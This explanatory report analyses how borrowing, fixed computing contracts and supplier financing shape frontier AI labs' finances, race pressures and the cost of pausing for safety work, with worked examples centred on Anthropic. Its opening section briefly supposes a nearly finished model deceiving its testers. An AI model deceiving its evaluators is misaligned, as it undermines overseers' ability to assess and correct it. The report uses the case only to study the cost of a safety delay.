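# How borrowing to fund AI affects the race between labs and their spending on safety

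## What leverage, a race and safety spending mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing, which the labs and their suppliers pay for partly with borrowed money and partly through contracts that commit a lab to payments years ahead. Such obligations affect how much risk any company takes and how long it can wait for a return. In AI they may also affect safety, because the labs are competing with one another while deciding how carefully to test systems that could do serious harm.

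A company that owes tens of billions of dollars a year may not be able to afford to stop and check its models. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of purchase and lease payments, mostly for computing, due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Suppose its staff saw signs that a nearly finished model was deceiving its testers, and wanted three months to investigate. If the payments fell evenly over the year, nearly $18 billion would come due during the investigation, while the company would have revenue from its older models but none from the new one. Whether it could afford the delay would depend on its cash, how many customers left for a rival in the meantime, and whether anyone would lend to it.

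### Debt, equity and the price of borrowing

A company can raise money by selling shares in itself (equity) or by borrowing (debt). *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, an investor guide from the American securities regulator, the SEC, explains the difference. A lender receives interest and, on a date called the maturity, the sum lent (the principal), but no more than that however well the company does. Shareholders own whatever is left over, and the company has no legal duty to pay them anything in a given year. If the company misses a payment of interest or principal, it is in default, and in a bankruptcy the lenders' claims come ahead of the shareholders'. Loan agreements often contain further conditions, called covenants, such as a ceiling on total debt. Breaking one may count as a default even if the company has made every payment on time.

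Lenders charge more when they doubt they will be repaid. The usual measure of that doubt is the credit spread, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2004) described as the gap between the yields on a company's bond and a US government bond of similar length. One 2026 deal included both a narrow spread and a wide one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a company set up for the deal borrowed money to buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The safest notes pay 1 percentage point more than US government debt, a second group pays 5.75%, and a third pays 8.5%. Broadcom, a large chip company, has promised to cover most losses on the first two groups and none on the third. Epoch AI notes that the 2.75-point difference between the second and third groups overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because holders of the 8.5% notes are also repaid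 last.

Companies usually refinance a maturing loan, which means they take out a new loan to repay the old one. Euromoney's *Rollover Risk* describes this as the invariable practice in the world's bond and loan markets. A company can therefore meet every interest payment and still fail when the principal falls due, if no lender will replace the old loan. Higher interest rates make refinancing harder even for a borrower whose business has not changed. Aquilina, Banerjee and Schrimpf (2023), in *How does the rise in interest rates affect debt rollover*, raised this danger about companies that had locked in low rates before rates rose. The timing of a debt can matter as much as its size. The economist Irving Fisher, quoted by Jungherr and Meier, wrote that "debts due at once are more embarrassing than debts due years hence".

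### One asset, bought with and without debt

Leverage is the use of borrowed money or other fixed obligations, which magnifies owners' gains and losses. Take an asset that costs 100. In one case the owners pay the whole price themselves. In the other they put in 20 and borrow 80. Leaving interest aside for the moment, a change of 15% in the asset's value gives these results:

| | 100 of equity, no debt | 20 of equity, 80 of debt |
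|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake at the start | 100 | 20 |
| After a 15% rise | 115 (gain of 15%) | 35 (gain of 75%) |
| After a 15% fall | 85 (loss of 15%) | 5 (loss of 75%) |

The asset is the same in both columns. The lenders are owed 80 whatever happens to the asset's value, so the owners take the whole gain or loss of 15, which is three quarters of the 20 they put in. Interest makes both outcomes worse. At 5% interest, the gain shrinks from 75% to 55% and the loss grows from 75% to 95%. Each extra point on the interest rate costs these owners 0.8 a year, or 4% of what they put in. In general, with an asset of value *A*, debt *D*, equity *E*, a return on the asset *r* and an interest rate *i*, the owners' return is (*rA* − *iD*) / *E*.

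A fall of 20% would leave the owners with nothing, and the lenders would bear any further loss. If the asset dropped by 40%, to 60, the owners would lose their 20 and the lenders would lose another 20, because a company's owners are not normally liable for the lenders' loss.

Refinancing can cause the trouble sooner. Suppose the asset's value has fallen to 85 when the loan matures, and new lenders will still lend 80% of that value, or 68. The owners must then find 12 in cash to repay the old loan of 80, or sell the asset, even if it works as well as before.

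### Why a computing contract can act like debt

The chapter *Leverage* in the textbook *Principles of Managerial Finance* defines leverage as the effect of fixed costs on shareholders' returns. Debt produces financial leverage, and other costs that stay the same when sales change produce operating leverage.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI lab. Suppose a lab sells 100 of AI services a year and spends 80 on computing, with no other costs. If it pays only for the computing it uses, a 15% fall in sales cuts its revenue to 85, its computing bill to 68 and its profit from 20 to 17. If it has promised to pay 80 regardless, the same fall cuts its profit to 5. That 75% drop matches the indebted owners' loss, even though the lab has borrowed nothing. With the same commitment, a 15% rise in sales would lift profit to 35, provided the existing capacity could serve it. The open textbook *Thinking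 About Operating Leverage* emphasizes the break-even point, which for this lab is sales of 80, below which it must draw on its reserves.

Leverage has so far worked in Anthropic's favor. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) found from the company's filing for a share sale that computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance.

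The contracts behind such costs are often take-or-pay, meaning the buyer must pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to a filing that Zinner quotes. Under the Google and Amazon agreements, Anthropic must make up any shortfall, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. A buyer that decides to use less computing, for safety or any other reason, therefore still has to pay the minimum.

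Some contracts are much easier to leave than others. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, let either company leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period ends in early 2027. Adding up the headline value of a lab's contracts therefore overstates what it must pay in a bad year. The short notice is also a risk for the lab, because the supplier can leave too.

A company's reported debt usually omits these promises. American accounting rules class them as unconditional purchase obligations, a category that includes take-or-pay contracts, according to the guide *ASC 440 Commitments*. Companies generally disclose such obligations in footnotes and leave them off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, according to the bank Morgan Stanley, as summarised by Zhao in *AI资本局*. A lease goes on the balance sheet once it begins, but a computing contract may not count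 as a lease if it names no particular chips or racks and gives the customer no control over specific equipment.

Credit analysts have long looked past that treatment in the electric power industry. Standard & Poor's, the rating agency, separated take-or-pay contracts for electricity from those under which the buyer paid only for power delivered, and treated the second kind as much less like debt. Fitch (2012), a rival agency, counted part of the cost of some take-or-pay power contracts as a debt-like obligation, while treating ordinary supply contracts as running expenses. Take-or-pay contracts still differ from debt in two ways. A lab that pays for computing gets computing it can put to other uses, while an interest payment buys nothing new. An American company in bankruptcy can also usually reject a supply contract, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages. But a lab trying to stay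 out of bankruptcy cannot do this, so for its managers a take-or-pay bill works much like a loan repayment.

The lab's promise often also supports someone else's borrowing. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp observed that one computing agreement can be a backlog of orders for the provider, evidence of future income for the provider's lender, and a purchase commitment for the customer. In the chip deal with the three groups of notes, the company that owns the chips owes the debt, and Anthropic owes lease payments. So the supplier has financial leverage and the lab has a fixed commitment, and trouble at one does not necessarily affect the other in the same way or at the same time.

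### What a lab buys and sells

A lab rents most of its computing from cloud companies and hires researchers and engineers. It sells access to its models through subscriptions or by charging for the amount of text and code that customers process. Google DeepMind is an exception because its parent, Alphabet, owns data centres and rents out computing to customers.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Its income is much less certain than its costs. About 80% of its revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to make its income more certain by offering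 discounts to businesses that sign for several years with a fixed minimum.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in, EconoTimes reported. The lab loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and its revenue cannot cover its bills if it arranges too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans for poor growth, near the 10th percentile of its scenarios, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected. If Anthropic does plan that way, it has some financial margin for an unexpected delay, though a delay for safety and a slump in demand could use up the same margin.

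### What makes it a race

Labs are in a race when each expects to gain by reaching a more capable model first and to lose if others do. Race dynamics are the pressure this puts on every competitor to move faster and take less care. The expected gain comes partly from ordinary business and partly from AI that helps to build better AI, which might turn a small lead into a large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such self-improvement. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would want pacing to bind the whole industry and would not undertake it alone. Companies write these filings partly to warn investors of what could go wrong, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic fears than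 of what it would do.

A lab with ample cash, no debt and no long contracts could still hurry because it expected a rival to get ahead, and people outside the company would still bear much of the harm from an accident. The question is whether leverage adds to the pressure to hurry. Formal models of AI races are relevant to how one firm's debt might change its rivals' choices.

### What counts as safety spending

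Safety spending is the money, staff and computing that a lab uses to study, test, monitor and limit a model's dangers. Research examines how models work and how to make them behave as intended. In testing, staff or outside evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a release. After the release, the lab monitors its products for misuse and failures. A lab also spends on safety when it delays a model, restricts who may use it or never sells it. This cost is lost revenue, so it does not appear in a safety budget, though it may be larger than the whole budget.

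Safety spending is hard to separate from commercial spending. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, and guarding a model against theft protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. A lab that wanted to look careful could count all of this work as safety spending, so the amounts that labs disclose may include work that also serves a commercial purpose.

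A fixed computing commitment can also make safety work cheaper or more expensive, depending on how busy the chips are. A lab under a take-or-pay contract owes the money whether its chips run safety tests, train the next model or sit idle. Another month of testing therefore adds almost nothing to its computing bill when it has spare capacity, but displaces paying customers or training runs when capacity is short.

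### Three links from obligations to safety

Financial obligations may limit how far ahead a lab can plan. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the resulting duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore legally accept lower profit for the sake of safety. But the company must still pay its suppliers on time, and a model that would earn more after a year of further checks does little to help with a payment due next month.

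Obligations may also change how much risk a lab takes. In the example of the 100-unit asset, the owners kept all the gain above the debt, while the lenders bore every loss beyond the first 20. Such owners may favour a gamble, and may skip a precaution that would mostly benefit the lenders. Lenders would rather the lab avoid gambles, because a large success pays them no more than a modest one. If they understand the danger and can write conditions into the loan, debt could make a lab more careful. Suppliers with take-or-pay contracts are also creditors in a sense, but their contracts don't necessarily give them any say over how a lab tests its models.

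A credit contraction, in which lenders charge more, demand stricter terms or stop lending, can force a lab to cut its budget. The lab in the earlier example has sales of 100 and a fixed computing bill of 80. If it pays its researchers and testers out of the remaining 20, a 15% fall in sales leaves 5 for all of them. In good times the lab could borrow to cover the difference until sales recovered. When lenders have withdrawn, it has to cut spending on researchers and testers because the computing bill is fixed. A credit contraction can also affect a lab that has never borrowed, if the company that owns its chips or data centres fails to refinance its debt and delivers the promised computing late or not at all.

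## Who has borrowed, and who has promised to pay

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) took both figures from the company's IPO filing. Other companies own the chips and buildings and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, so adding the lab's commitments to its suppliers' debts would count the same computing twice.

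### One dollar, from lender to lab

Broadcom (2026) announced the chip-leasing deal for Anthropic in June with Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms. Lenders have agreed to provide $34.5 billion to the deal's special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own an asset and carry the debt that paid for it.

An insurer collects money from people saving for retirement and lends it to the vehicle, perhaps through a fund that Apollo manages. The vehicle spends it on racks of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps to build, so part of the money becomes revenue for Broadcom. Anthropic leases the racks for five years and pays the rent with revenue from its customers. The vehicle uses the rent to pay the insurer interest and eventually repay the loan.

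Broadcom has given the lenders a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay if a weaker tenant or borrower does not. It covers the $30 billion of senior notes but not the $4.5 billion of junior notes, whose holders are repaid last. According to Epoch AI, if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale left the senior lenders short, Broadcom would pay them the difference, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

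Suppose the vehicle had borrowed the full amount and repaid none of it when the rent stopped. The losses would depend on the price of used chips:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | nothing | nothing | $1.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

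The vehicle also raised some equity, according to Quartz (2026), and those investors would lose everything in all three cases. Less money is at risk in the early months because lenders release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The Next Web (2026) observed that Broadcom was in effect underwriting demand for its own chips. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying during a slump in demand for AI, when used chips would fetch little and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones. The backstop would therefore cost Broadcom most when it could least afford it. Because the senior lenders can rely on Broadcom, they have little reason to study how Anthropic runs its business. The junior lenders have more reason to, but they hold only 13% of the debt.

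Five project companies have also borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres to house the racks. They will rent these to Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe rent. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack failed too. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return for its promise, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. TeraWulf's stake in the project would absorb any remaining loss before the lenders did. The lenders still receive 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

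The chip and building loans come to nearly $50 billion, and Anthropic is not the borrower on any of them.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Borrowed money can also pay for a lab's computing through two cloud companies. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. A lender may finance a neocloud that rents its chips to a hyperscaler such as Microsoft, which then sells computing to a lab. If the lab stopped paying, Microsoft would still owe the neocloud, and Microsoft's shareholders would take the loss. The neocloud's lenders would be safe until Microsoft's contract ran out.

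*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes how CoreWeave, a large neocloud, raised $7.5 billion from investors including funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. This is private credit, which means lending by investment funds and similar institutions outside the public bond market. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the lenders need customers to renew, or others to rent chips that will by then be several years old. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032.

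Some hyperscalers use special-purpose vehicles too. Meta owns 20% of the venture behind Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A vehicle called Beignet borrowed roughly $27 billion for the project, about 90% of its value. Meta's leases can run to 2049, but it can leave every four years. If it leaves and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Schmedders cites a calculation by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the project has $1.12 available for each dollar of debt payments due. An 11% fall in the project's cash would use up that margin.

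Meta has a similar stake in a campus in El Paso, for which another vehicle issued about $12.5 billion of bonds. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles. S&P evidently considers their debt about as safe as Meta's own, even though Meta is not the borrower.

Leases add to what the hyperscalers owe. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Amazon has $165 billion of leases that have not started. Amazon is a far larger company than Anthropic, but this is about half of Anthropic's figure for June, mainly because Amazon owns much of its capacity and Anthropic rents nearly everything.

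These deals are a small part of the borrowing for AI. To indicate the scale, Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Much of that shortfall would be profit the owners never earned. Lenders would lose money only where the shortfall exceeded both the owners' returns and the equity that absorbs losses before the debt does.

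### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic published its first full list of commitments on 2 November 2026, when it amended its filing to include results for the third quarter. The total was $895.4 billion. Eight days later a further amendment raised it to $900.9 billion. Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and the categories below overlap:

| Commitment | Amount | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
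| All purchases and leases, to 2045 | $900.9 billion | 10 November |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | 10 November |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 10 November |
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | 2 November |
| Conditional, or open to termination | $213.8 billion | 2 November |
| Estimated payments outside the total | $150–175 billion | 2 November |

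Google is due $121.3 billion in take-or-pay minimums, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, provided each delivers the capacity. Sean calculates that these payments together average about $34 billion a year. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google figure had been $114.5 billion only a week earlier. The total owed regardless of use is probably higher than the $276.2 billion these minimums add up to, since other long-term contracts may also contain minimums.

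Anthropic's conditional commitments give it less freedom than the word "conditional" suggests. The conditions include whether suppliers can obtain financing, sites and regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If a supplier cannot borrow, Anthropic may not have to pay, but it also loses computing it was counting on. The conditions hardly affect the first year, since only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments falls before the end of September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

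The payments outside the total come from contracts with no fixed dollar amount, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports. Most are for additional TPU computing from Google between 2028 and 2031.

### Anthropic's income and cash

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure costs grew faster, by about 77%, and rose to 58% of revenue, from 55% in the first half. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which currently cost much more than its long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge, with no immediate cash cost, for matching employees' donations. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

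Before share-based pay and the donation charge, Anthropic's operating profit was 15% of revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A 15% fall in revenue would have eliminated this profit if costs had stayed the same.

About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, so the net loss matters little here. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. When investors value the company more highly, the shares promised to the noteholders become worth more, and accountants record the increase as an expense.

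At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could draw another $14.8 billion from a credit line. Before fees, it received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public in November and a further $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to seven companies (Anthropic, 2026). Its cash, investments and share sales add up to $249.5 billion, ignoring what it has earned and spent since September.

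### Suppliers that finance their customers

The seven companies were Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them sell computing, chips or memory, so some of the $26.0 billion will probably return to them as Anthropic buys their products, an arrangement known as circular financing. The shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the suppliers cannot use them to influence how the lab is run.

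Suppliers can also lend to labs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. Interest compounds at 9% instead of falling due in cash, so payments are low at first and larger later. At that rate, a balance of $42 billion would grow to nearly $65 billion in five years. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which gives the lab another reason to want sales quickly.

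Google owns shares in Anthropic, sells it cloud computing, designs many of the chips it uses and guarantees the rent on its data centres. It also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind. If Anthropic failed, Google DeepMind would have one fewer rival, but Google would lose money on its shares, lose a customer that owes it at least $121.3 billion and perhaps have to pay Fluidstack's landlords.

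Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier may be getting its own money back as revenue. But suppliers provided only about 22% of what Anthropic raised in November, and Anthropic's customers paid it about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The share purchases shift risk from Anthropic to the suppliers, since Anthropic never has to repay the money. Broadcom's notes increase the risk for both sides.

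### OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind

Broadcom named OpenAI alongside Anthropic as an intended user of its leasing platform, which it hopes will finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. The first deal provides about $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt. If the rest cost the same per gigawatt and relied as heavily on debt, the platform would need to borrow roughly $700 billion in total, but only the first $35 billion is a deal so far. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Comparing its leverage with Anthropic's would require knowing how much OpenAI must pay whether or not it uses the computing, which the headline values of its contracts do not show.

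SpaceXAI is a lab that also rents computing to a rival, Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal, and Cape Fear Advisors estimates it at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That would be $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Either side can leave at short notice, so SpaceX cannot count on the income for years ahead. Cape Fear Advisors also notes that SpaceX borrows on its own credit, while several of Anthropic's longer-term suppliers must raise money against their contracts.

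This comparison doesn't work for Google DeepMind, because any payment for using Google's data centres stays within its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's other businesses can also support the lab through a bad year. The financial pressure on DeepMind therefore depends more on what Alphabet decides to give it than on Alphabet's debts.

### Is Anthropic heavily leveraged?

Three reasonable measures give three different answers:

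| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt to equity value | $49.7 billion / $1.5 trillion | 3% |
| Next year's commitments to annualized revenue | $70.7 billion / $67.8 billion | 104% |
| Cash to next year's commitments | $249.5 billion / $70.7 billion | 3.5 times |

The debt measure takes its equity value from the $83 share price in the November sale, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The debt figure counts all the loans for the leased chips and the Fluidstack buildings as Anthropic's own. It leaves out the convertible notes, which Mowshowitz regards as already converted in practice. Adding Broadcom's $42 billion of notes in full would raise the ratio to 6%, but might count some chip rent twice. By this measure Anthropic has very little leverage. But the $1.5 trillion is investors' estimate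 of the company's future profits, and it would fall in the same circumstances that made the debt hard to pay. If the value fell to a fifth of that, the 6% would become about 31%.

Anthropic looks stretched on the revenue measure because the payments due in a year exceed a year of sales at the third-quarter rate, even before counting salaries or other costs. But that measure assumes no growth, and Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in a single quarter. The cash measure is reassuring because Anthropic has raised so much money from shareholders. Even without the November sale, its cash and short-term investments would cover next year's commitments 1.9 times.

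Mowshowitz, emphasizing Anthropic's cash, noted in October that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A company in that position does not need to borrow to get through a bad year. Kahn instead emphasizes that payments are fixed for years while customers can leave at any time.

Kahn's concern carries more weight for the years after 2027. Of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, $70.7 billion is due next year. That leaves about $381 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year to support those payments, three times the current rate. It would reach that level within a year at the third quarter's pace of growth, but would need six years at 20% a year. The amount due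 also depends on the conditional contracts. If all of them were due before 2031 and all fell through, payments would drop to about $53 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current revenue, but the company would have much less computing to earn revenue with.

Anthropic therefore has little financial leverage and a great deal of operating leverage, most of which will take effect after 2027. For now it could survive a long interruption, because its $249.5 billion would cover every commitment for about two and a half years without revenue, if it had no other costs. Nearly $18 billion of payments would fall due during the three-month investigation imagined earlier, which would use about 7% of that money even if every customer left. From late 2027 to 2030, payments would average about $29 billion every three months, and by then Anthropic may have spent much of the cash.

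## How fixed payments raise the cost of waiting

Anthropic would owe nearly $18 billion for those three months whether it investigated the model or released it on time, so the cost of the delay is what the company would lose by waiting, not the bill itself. A lab that rents computing by the hour can stop renting while it investigates, but one with fixed payments must find other work for the chips or pay for them to sit idle.

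### What a delay costs

Suppose a lab owes fixed payments of *K* a year for computing and delays a model by *d* years. During the delay it can keep a share *f* of its capacity busy, on existing work or something new, and that work is worth what the computing costs. The delay then costs roughly:

(1 − *f*) · *K* · *d* + lost profit from slower growth + the extra cost of refinancing

The first term is the payment for idle chips, which a lab without commitments would avoid by not renting them. Lost profit here means profit after computing costs, because counting all of the new model's revenue as lost would count the cost of the same chips twice.

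The example below uses a lab about the size of Anthropic, with these assumptions:

- It owes $70 billion a year, spread evenly, and its revenue stays at $68 billion a year during the delay.
- The new model would add $40 billion a year to revenue from the day of its release, and 15% of that would be profit.
- The lab must replace $20 billion of old loans with new five-year loans. Lenders add 1 percentage point to the interest rate after a three-month delay and 3 points after a twelve-month delay.
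- No customer leaves for good.

| Cost in $ billion | 3 months, *f* = 0.9 | 3 months, *f* = 0.2 | 12 months, *f* = 0.9 | 12 months, *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | 1.75 | 14 | 7 | 56 |
| Lost profit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Extra interest over five years | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4.25 | 16.5 | 16 | 65 |

A lab that paid only for the computing it used would lose $2.5 billion by waiting three months and $9 billion by waiting twelve. Fixed payments therefore multiply the cost of waiting by less than two if the lab can keep 90% of its chips in use, but by about seven if it can keep only 20% in use.

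The $40 billion is the least certain assumption. Cape Fear Advisors estimated Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters at $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. With no growth it would be about $68 billion, so a year without growth could mean $14 billion to $126 billion in lost sales. The cost of a three-month delay still depends more on *f*. Tripling the new model's revenue would add $3 billion to that cost, while lowering *f* from 0.9 to 0.2 would add more than $12 billion.

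The value of *f* would be roughly 0.2 if customers kept using the older models and every research chip sat idle. Kahn's figures imply that serving customers took about a fifth of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, although the figures are hard to reconcile with the company's total for computing costs. A lab has little reason to leave so many chips idle, so an *f* nearer 0.9 seems more realistic for most pauses in training.

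### Why sunk costs still matter

Economists teach managers to ignore sunk costs, which are costs they can no longer avoid. On this view, the contracts a lab has already signed should not affect whether it waits.

A lab with unlimited cash would be right to ignore its fixed payments. It would still choose differently from a lab without contracts, because extra use of its chips costs it nothing. Suppose a training run needs $5 billion of computing and would bring in $3 billion after all other costs. A lab that had to buy the computing would lose $2 billion, so it would decline. A lab that already owed the $5 billion, and had no better use for the chips, would be $3 billion better off if it went ahead. It would go ahead even if it valued the run's safety risk at $1 billion. This would not be the sunk-cost mistake, because the lab would owe the $5 billion either way.

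Labs don't have unlimited cash, either. A lab that cannot make an unavoidable payment is in default, however sensible its reasons for waiting.

The objection also doesn't apply before the lab signs, when it can still pay more for a contract that is easier to leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic buys its more expensive short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, but the higher price also gives a rough idea of what a lab might pay to be able to stop.

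### Pausing training, releases or service

A pause in training frees chips that the lab can use to test the unfinished model or serve customers of its older models. At Anthropic, freed chips might replace some of the computing it buys on short-term contracts, though the company would save money only once it could exit those contracts.

If the lab finishes a model but holds it back, it can use the training chips for the next one. Only the capacity it had reserved for the finished model's customers sits idle. The lab loses the expected sales at once, whereas a pause in training wouldn't reduce sales until months later, when the model would have been ready.

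A pause in serving customers is much worse, because revenue stops while most bills still have to be paid. Customers who pay by usage owe nothing during the pause, and some will not come back. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. The dispute did not involve a pause, but the move suggests that even a very large customer can switch within months.

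The length of time a lab can survive any of these pauses is its runway:

runway = cash / (yearly outgoings − revenue)

The formula applies only when outgoings exceed revenue. Suppose the lab in the example also spends $18 billion a year on salaries and other costs, about what Anthropic's third-quarter results imply. Its total outgoings are then $88 billion a year.

| Cash at the start | Runway if revenue stays at $68 billion | Runway if revenue stops |
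|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 12 months | under 3 months |
| $250 billion | 12.5 years | 2.8 years |

With $20 billion, the lab could pause training for three months but could not stop serving customers for that long. How long the cash lasts also depends on how the lab uses the freed chips. Using them for safety tests raises *f*, because the work is worth doing, but brings in no cash.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, wrote that Anthropic has ample cash for now but will probably spend it quickly if it cannot raise more. That seems too pessimistic if only its existing commitments are counted. Anthropic's position is close to the second row of the table, except that its payments will rise from about $70 billion a year to an average of $117 billion after September 2027. With that increase, its cash would last more than four years if revenue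 never grew again, and a little over two years if revenue stopped altogether. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing, and each new contract would shorten those periods.

### Terms that set a deadline

Some loans mature before the project they paid for has earned enough to repay them. If a data centre opens six months late, it has collected six months' less rent when its loan falls due, and the developer must refinance with less income to show a lender. CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company developing a data centre for Meta, tried to limit this risk when it sold $2.3 billion of bonds in 2026. Dong Jing (2026) reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that the company promised to repay some of the principal in instalments. That leaves less to refinance at the end, but payments start earlier, so a delay would strain the company's finances sooner. The developer has to meet these deadlines,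 and they affect a lab only if the developer runs out of money and delivers late, or writes strict dates into the lab's lease.

Labs face deadlines of their own when investors make funding depend on milestones. Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030, according to Zinner. Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months falls short. The total available falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering, so Google's purchase in November may already have reduced it.

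A test based on twelve months of revenue leaves a fair amount of room for a short pause. If a lab with steady sales served nobody for three months, its twelve-month revenue would fall by a quarter. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing for three months, its twelve-month revenue would still rise, because the new quarter would replace a much smaller one from the year before. Anthropic has historically exceeded its targets, but Rijo found that it redacted them in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot work out how long it could pause without missing one.

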